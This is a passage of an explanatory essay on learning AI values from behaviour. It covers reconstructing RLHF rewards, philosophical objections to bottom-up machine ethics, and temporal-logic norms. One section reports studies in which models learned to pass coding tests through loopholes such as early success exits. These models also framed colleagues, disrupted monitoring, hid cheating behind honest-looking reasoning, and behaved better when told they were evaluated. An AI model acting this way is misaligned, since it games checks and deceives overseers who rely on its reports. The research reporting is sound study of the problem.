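| Copying, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Copying, then maximising the inferred reward | 85.8% |

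Maximising helpfulness and harmlessness directly made the copying model worse. The inferred reward used the same two scores, but combined them with each other and with the remaining features in a way learned from the expert's examples. This is a good argument for inferring a reward instead of assuming that more of each virtue is always better.

The title is misleading, though, because GPT-5.1 wrote the examples. A second model scored their helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third judged the results. The experiment shows that the method can extract useful information from demonstrations, but the values it recovered were those of an AI model.

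Beigi and colleagues try to reconstruct what a model learned to pursue during RLHF, using only its replies and those of the model before RLHF. They train a new network to score one reply from the trained model above several from the original. If two replies were equally likely before RLHF, and the model now gives the first 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the first reply's reward must be higher by β × ln 4, by the same calculation as for the routes in the park.

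The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. When Beigi and colleagues trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, judges preferred the new models to the originals about half the time, as expected if they were equally good. The researchers acknowledge that other rewards could explain the same behaviour, but they want a reward accurate enough to reveal reward hacking. In RLHF, reward hacking can mean giving long answers because the reward model favours length, or agreeing with users who are wrong.

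To find reward hacking, researchers broke the reconstructed reward into many small features and looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to known examples of it. This method identified hacked replies with more than 90 per cent precision. Retraining without the features found this way, or with a penalty for them, reduced the hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3 per cent of their earlier level. Because someone has to supply the examples first, the method can explain and repair faults that people have noticed but may miss those that nobody has thought to look for.

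### When cheating earns the reward

A flawed reward can also affect behaviour outside the task it was meant for. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) describes that study and how Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated it at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models.

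In both studies, a model earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, but the tests have loopholes. For example, a program can exit early with a code that signals success, whether or not it has solved the problem. To inform the models about the loopholes, the researchers either described them in the prompt, with an instruction not to use them, or first trained the models on invented articles and blog posts about them. Golechha and colleagues wrote about 70,000 such documents. After training, they gave the models six tests of misaligned behaviour unrelated to programming problems.

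All four models learned to cheat in most runs when the prompt described the loopholes, even though the prompt also forbade using them. When knowledge of the loopholes came from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often some of the cheating models then misbehaved.

| Model and source of knowledge | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
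|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating appears reliably but wider misalignment does not. Misalignment also varies widely between tests, which the averages don't show. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the test about framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 percentage points, and the model showed no misalignment on two of the other tests.

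The cause of the misalignment is also less certain than the Anthropic result suggests. To isolate the effect of cheating, the researchers trained comparison models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. After training on documents, the cheating Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had also become slightly misaligned. For Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model, training on the documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect.

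One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but rewarding the cheating no longer trains it to disobey instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported clearer results with this remedy than Golechha and colleagues, who tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B. The model learned to cheat under all six, and fastest when the prompt asked it to. The highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting monitoring occurred with inoculation prompts. These results show that developers can't assume the method will work on every model, though with only one run for each prompt, they don't show that it fails.

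The penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, which RLHF also uses, did not reliably prevent cheating even when it was strong. In two pairs of runs that differed only in the penalty, models with the stronger one more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem in their reasoning and then submitted a cheat, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating.

Tests of misalignment may also understate it. Telling a misaligned Olmo 32B in its prompt that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well. Golechha and colleagues are not confident in this result, because they tested only two models on small samples. If it holds, a developer who trains a model on a flawed reward and tests it for side effects could miss misbehaviour that occurs outside tests.

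## Is learning what people do the same as learning what is right?

Behaviour alone cannot establish what a person values. Even if researchers could infer anyone's values from their actions, a machine that learned those values perfectly could still act wrongly, because people lie, steal and discriminate. Some critics of bottom-up machine ethics argue that more data would not help, because the machine would still be learning what people value rather than what is right.

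### From "is" to "ought"

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use this observation against machines that learn ethics purely from data:

1. A machine that learns values from behaviour has only facts to work with, such as what people did, chose or said.
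2. No valid argument leads from facts alone to a conclusion about what somebody ought to do.
3. What the machine learns therefore cannot establish how it ought to act.
4. To establish that, its designers need ethical principles that they can justify independently of behaviour.

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes an agent in a simulated shop that values a trinket at 60. Buying the trinket costs 30, and getting caught stealing it carries a penalty of 100. Buying is therefore worth 30, while stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so the agent does better by stealing whenever that chance is below 30 per cent. An algorithm that correctly inferred this agent's reward from its behaviour would learn to shoplift.

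Designers could use better examples, but Kim and colleagues doubt that unbiased ones exist. Psychologists have found that people who sincerely want to act well still favour their own group and overlook wrongdoing that benefits them. Professional ethicists' judgements are just as vulnerable to bias. Anyone who filters the data also needs a standard of good behaviour, and taking it from the data would be circular.

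A designer could make the argument valid by adding a premise, such as "machines ought to have our values no matter what". Kim and colleagues accept this, but ask which facts could justify such a premise. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about methods in which a robot learns a person's reward by interacting with them. These methods assume that this reward is the right goal, which is the point in question.

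The best answer is to use a weaker premise, for example that people's careful judgements are usually a good guide to what is right. Behaviour is then evidence of what is right without entailing it, just as a thermometer reading is good evidence that a room is warm for anyone who trusts thermometers. This premise also explains why an ethicist's verdicts on medical cases are better training data than a record of shoplifting.

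Kim and colleagues could ask for a justification of this premise too. But they base their own system on deontology and say they do not try to defend it in the paper, so both sides rely on an ethical premise that somebody has to defend elsewhere. Kim and colleagues also accept that learning from behaviour avoids the fallacy if ethical principles validate what the machine learns. Their argument therefore shows that data alone cannot establish what is right, which is a good reason for designers to state their ethical premises openly.

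### Do people become good in the same way?

People also learn morality from others. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) use Aristotle's account of how people become virtuous to defend machine learning on these grounds. As Sanderse (2023) explains, Aristotle thought that people acquire intellectual virtues through instruction and moral virtues through habit. He also held that practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation requires, takes experience, so the young cannot have it. Berberich and Diepold conclude that a machine cannot act well until it has learned from realistic cases.

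Some writers compare practice to reinforcement learning, and learning from admirable people to inverse reinforcement learning. Kaas (2022), in *Implementing machine ethics*, likewise argues that reinforcement learning is the best way to "raise" ethical machines.

Training does resemble habituation in some ways. *EudAImonia*, an essay on virtue ethics and AI, stresses that a virtuous character requires repeated virtuous acts, and reinforcement learning involves plenty of repetition. The effects of training can also spread beyond the training task, as a character trait would, although they spread unevenly in the studies of language models that learned to cheat.

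The main difference is that, for Aristotle, practice changes what a person enjoys. Someone who practises generosity comes to enjoy being generous and then no longer needs praise for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy but not the reward. With a bonus of 3 for helping, the hospital robot assigns a value of 11 to helping and 9 to driving past. If its designer removes the bonus and the robot keeps learning, the value of helping falls to 9.5 after one more try and to 8.75 after two. The robot then stops helping because driving past has the higher value.

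Inverse reinforcement learning comes closer to habituation, because the agent acquires a reward function of its own. A robot that inferred the porters' concern for visitors would keep helping when nobody praised it. But it would acquire the porters' bad habits in the same way, and would be unable to tell which of their habits were bad.

Berberich and Diepold include self-reflection among the sources of a moral reward, alongside other people's reactions and good examples. An agent could look back on what it did and score itself, but it would already need a standard of good conduct to do so.

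They also argue that noticing a moral situation is often harder than deciding what to do about it. When an elderly woman boards a full bus, passengers can easily tell that they should offer her a seat, but one absorbed in a phone may not notice her. Most of the experiments on ethical agents skip this difficulty. The designers list the relevant features in advance, such as whether a baby is crying or a ghost is edible, so the agent never has to discover that they matter.

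Someone must also choose the admirable people. Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture could choose its own examples democratically. Historical accounts of saints and heroes contain too little data and describe a different world, so Berberich and Diepold propose recording how ordinary people handle a standard set of situations. They expect people who know they are being recorded to behave better than usual. That may be true, but the recordings would still show what people do when they want to look good.

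Parents face the same problem and solve it by relying on moral views they already hold. Upbringing explains how a child comes to act well, but not what makes the action right. Similarly, a child may learn by drill that 7 × 8 is 56, but the drill doesn't make it true. The comparison with upbringing therefore counters the claim that learning from examples cannot produce good behaviour, but not Kim and colleagues' argument, which is about justification.

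Defenders of the approach concede some of this. Kaas accepts that machines lack people's normative commitments, and warns against moral complacency in settings that call for human judgement. Groff and Symons (2023) leave open whether a machine could make wise judgement calls even in principle. In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) notes that hardly anyone has tried to implement the core of virtue ethics, and outlines a design that learns from the bottom up.

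Berberich and Diepold see the main challenge as specifying a reward for *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's term for living well as a whole. They reject pleasure as a substitute, although it would be much easier to measure. If designers have to write the reward for living well, most of the ethics will come from them.

### Norms that depend on the past

Even a faultless teacher would not satisfy Arnold and colleagues, because they object to the form of what inverse reinforcement learning produces:

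1. It produces a reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.
2. For any such reward, at least one of the best policies chooses its actions from the current state alone.
3. Some norms require different actions in the same state, depending on what happened earlier.
4. No reward of this kind can therefore ensure that an agent keeps those norms.

They illustrate this with an abstract example of three states, which one can picture as two hospital wards and the corridor between them. Fairness requires a robot to alternate between the wards, so if it enters the corridor from ward A, it should go on to ward B, and vice versa. The state records only the robot's location, so the corridor is the same state in both cases.

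A robot that always turns towards ward B will break the norm every time after the first, because it keeps returning to the same ward. This is worse than Arnold and colleagues say, since they claim that any fixed policy breaks the norm half the time. The robot can do no better than breaking it half the time, and it has to choose at random to do that.

They propose stating such norms in logic instead of converting them into rewards. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, give the example of a care robot that should look after a patient only with consent. The patient occasionally gives or withdraws consent, and the robot has to act on the latest answer. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express the norm with three operators:

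- **G** means "now and at every later step".
- **X** means "at the next step".
- **U** means "until".

Half of the norm then reads:

G (consent given → ((X care given) U consent withdrawn))

Whenever the patient gives consent, the robot must provide care at every step until the patient withdraws consent. The other half of the rule forbids care after a withdrawal until the patient consents again.

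A robot can also learn a norm like this from behaviour. An earlier algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz generates many candidate formulas, keeps the promising ones and varies them. It scores each formula on its length and on how badly the demonstrators violate it. The violation score is the fewest steps one would have to delete from the record for the rest to comply. If a robot neglects a consenting patient at two steps, for example, the score is 2 before discounting. A good formula is short, and demonstrators violate it much less than an agent acting at random would.

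To follow the formula, the robot converts it into an automaton, a simple machine that processes the states in order and stores only the information the norm requires, which here is the patient's last answer.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning on the consent norm, using 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing at 30 to 70 per cent of steps. They attribute these errors to its lack of memory, but the state includes whether the robot gave care at the previous step. A robot could therefore keep the norm perfectly after the first signal by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating its last action.

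The failure more likely came from the kind of reward the algorithm could use. It could attach rewards only to states, and the next state depended only on the robot's latest action and on chance. Any reward of this kind favours the same action everywhere, so the robot would learn to give care either always or never. A reward for particular actions in particular states would have avoided this.

The comparison was also one-sided, because Kasenberg and colleagues did not try to infer the consent norm with their own method. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. They did test the method on 50 simulated agents pursuing random rewards in a small grid. The norms it inferred often led to nearly as much reward as the agents had earned, so the method can be useful even when the demonstrators are not following a norm.

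### Adding memory to the state

These criticisms do not refute the example of the two wards, but it has an easy solution. If the state also records the last ward visited, the robot can learn to alternate from an ordinary reward. Kasenberg and colleagues expected this reply, and answer that designers would have to know in advance which facts about the past will matter, which is almost the same as already knowing the norm.

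If the robot recorded everything, nobody would have to decide in advance what it should remember, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly. The consent example has only six states, yet over 30 steps they can form more than 10²³ sequences. The robot would almost never meet the same history twice, so it could not learn separately what to do in each one. Instead, it could learn what to remember while it learns the norm. Their method does this, and they acknowledge that a neural network with a memory could do it too, though its memory would be hard to interpret.

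The argument against recording everything has become weaker because it assumes that the agent treats every history as a separate case. A neural network can respond similarly to similar histories, and a language model takes a whole conversation as its input. The behaviour such a model learns from rewards may therefore depend on earlier promises or refusals. Norms about the past don't require temporal logic, but its formulas are much easier for a person to read and correct than a network is.

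*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* also criticises rewards because people find them difficult to interpret and because they may not carry over to new environments. Arnold and colleagues had already argued that an agent can learn what to do without learning why. Calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand are very different actions, but both can satisfy the norm of attending to someone in pain. Learning only the actions would not teach an agent what they have in common.

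People also judge an action by the intention behind it and by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A robot in a queue should be able to explain that it wants a ticket and that people are served in order, not just report that it has learned to stand there.

A written norm provides part of this explanation. The care robot could cite the patient's refusal, but the formula does not give the reason consent matters. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that learning a norm's spirit requires common-sense inference as well as data.

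### Can one number hold several reasons?

Knoks and Slavkovik examine more closely what a justification would require. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other evaluative terms mean and how they relate, and which groups these terms into four main categories. Their example is a person who could buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. The table shows the categories and the parts of a reinforcement learning system to which Knoks and Slavkovik think each one can apply.

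| Category | In the example | Actions and policies | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic: right, wrong, required, forbidden | Donating is right | Yes | No |
| Evaluative: good, bad, better, worse | Donating is better than flying | Yes | Yes |
| Fittingness: justified, appropriate | Donating because people are dying is fitting, but donating because most doctors have brown eyes is not | Yes | No |
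| Reasons: for, against | The fact that people are dying is a reason to donate | No | Yes |

Rewards cannot be right or wrong, because they come in degrees and rightness does not. An action can be bad in itself and still be right as part of a longer plan. For example, a detour has a negative reward, but it is part of the best policy if it leads to someone who needs help.

Knoks and Slavkovik have doubts about their own suggestion that rewards can represent reasons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

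1. To justify an action, an agent has to cite the reasons that make it right overall.
2. Most actions have several reasons for and against them, and these reasons differ in kind.
3. An ordinary reward function gives each action in each state only one number.
4. The number does not show which reasons went into it, so the agent cannot use it to justify the action.

In an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, a person breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise is still a reason to go to the dinner, and it explains why the person should apologise to the friend. The hospital robot loses this kind of information because its bonus of 3 for helping and its penalty of 1 for the delay are added into a single reward of 2. The robot can't tell from that total that anyone had to wait, so it has no basis for apologising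 to the next ward.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three published systems.

| System | What they approve of | What they object to |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues: an agent asks whether to bake or kill | It has a reward function for ethics alone | The policy is moral only by accident, and the agent has no other goal |
| Noothigattu and colleagues: Pac-Man spares the ghosts | The agent has a goal besides acting morally | The learned reward mixes ethics with the game score |
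| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues: an agent ranks several values | Separate rewards can represent different moral reasons | The ranking never changes, and it includes the agent's own task as an ethical value |

The third system does best, but its ranking is fixed, whereas most philosophers think that which reason matters more depends on the situation. Saving a child from drowning matters more than keeping a promise, but a promise can sometimes matter more than someone's welfare. The agent's own task may also rank above some of the ethical values, and Knoks and Slavkovik argue that training will then sometimes teach the agent to act immorally. They would rank the task last, so that the agent chooses the most useful policy among the moral ones.

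The complaint about the ranking applies more to strict orders than to separate rewards. Suppose saving the drowning child scores 100 for welfare, treating a grazed knee scores 1, and keeping the promise scores 5. An agent that maximises a weighted sum with equal weights would break the promise to save the child but not to treat the knee. An agent that follows a strict order with welfare first would break the promise in both cases.

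### How far separate rewards answer the objection

If the hospital robot keeps its rewards separate, it can report that it stopped because the visitor needed help, and that the delay counted against stopping. Its designers can check this explanation by asking what the robot would have learned to do without the bonus for helping. It would have driven past, so it stopped because of the bonus. Arnold and colleagues want an ethical agent to be able to answer counterfactual questions like this one.

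But the separate rewards would not explain why a visitor's need is a reason to stop. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this is a different question, which needs a moral theory to answer. A utilitarian might mention the visitor's discomfort and a follower of Kant might mention dignity, but they can still agree that the visitor's need makes stopping right. A robot can therefore give a useful justification without settling which theory is correct, and most people's justifications go no further.

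The reply works only if each reward has a meaning. A reward that designers write for safety or comfort has one, but a learned reward may not. Peschl and colleagues, for instance, learn a separate reward from each demonstrator so that an agent can deal with conflicting norms. This keeps the disagreement visible, but "the second demonstrator would have done this" is not a moral reason. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues come closer to rewards that can serve as reasons. They learn a reward for each named value from experts' comparisons, but people had to choose the values first.

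### Learning within stated principles

Hybrid designs are based on the view that people must supply some of the ethics. Kim and colleagues give learning the smallest role. In their system, every decision follows an action plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Applying an ethical principle to each plan produces a test proposition, which has to be true for the plan to be ethical. The machine then uses data to find out whether the proposition is true.

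| Action plan | Principle | What has to be true | What the data might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal an item from a shop if you want it and can get away with it | Everyone with the same reasons could act the same way | Thieves would still get away with it if everyone did this | Shop owners would add security, so the plan fails |
| Use an ambulance's siren whenever this would save time | The same | Sirens would still save time if ambulances used them on every trip | Drivers would start ignoring sirens, so the plan fails |
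| Pull out into a main road without waiting for a gap | Do as much good as any other permissible action | Waiting would do no more good | The answer depends on what local drivers expect |

The last plan shows the strength of this approach. In some countries, drivers expect others to pull out and make room for them, but elsewhere this could cause a crash. The machine has to learn the local custom, but it treats the custom as a fact that affects safety. By contrast, the driving agent built by Varys and colleagues treats behaviour as acceptable because it is common, unless a written rule forbids it.

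One drawback is that the part of the system that makes ethical decisions must consist of explicit rules. Kim and colleagues consider this practical, since an ordinary car already runs on more than 100,000 lines of code. They add that engineers can extract approximate rules from a learned system and test those.

It may be hard to tell which conditions in an extracted rule are reasons. Suppose a thief adds "and my name is Zebedee Quill" to the plan for stealing. Hardly anyone else has that name, so shops would not add security and the plan would pass. Kim and colleagues block this trick by requiring the most general reasons the agent takes to justify the action. People can usually identify their own reasons, but a rule extracted from a neural network might have dozens of conditions, none of which anyone meant as a justification.

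The principles can also leave out considerations that a reward would include. In another of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Failing to brake would violate the pedestrian's autonomy, because the pedestrian's plans are incompatible with serious injury. Braking passes the test as long as it is possible to avoid a crash with the car behind, even if that is unlikely. The driver should therefore brake, which is probably right, but the answer would be the same whether the chance of a crash was 1 per cent or 99 per cent. A learning agent with a sensible reward would weigh the risk of a crash against the risk to the pedestrian.

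Arnold and colleagues leave more to learning. Their agent maximises its reward, but only among the actions that best satisfy a set of stated norms. In a three-by-three grid with two goals, for example, a norm forbids the agent to enter the nearer goal, so it learns the way to the other. The agent never has to break a norm to find out that an action is forbidden, which matters a great deal when the action is as harmful as stabbing someone. But it also cannot discover through experience that the norm was a mistake.

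Kim and colleagues ask what such an agent still learns within its limits. If it learns further ethical norms from behaviour, it again faces the problem of getting from "is" to "ought". If it learns only facts, people have to supply all the ethics. This describes the choice fairly, but learning some norms from behaviour is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. A robot that learns local queueing manners doesn't need the same justification as one that decides whether to override a patient's refusal.

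People still have to agree on the principles that set the limits. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. Whether people endorse a principle is a fact about them, so this proposal also relies on the ethical premise that people should have a say in the rules for machines that affect them. This premise is much easier to defend than the premise that machines should copy whatever people do.
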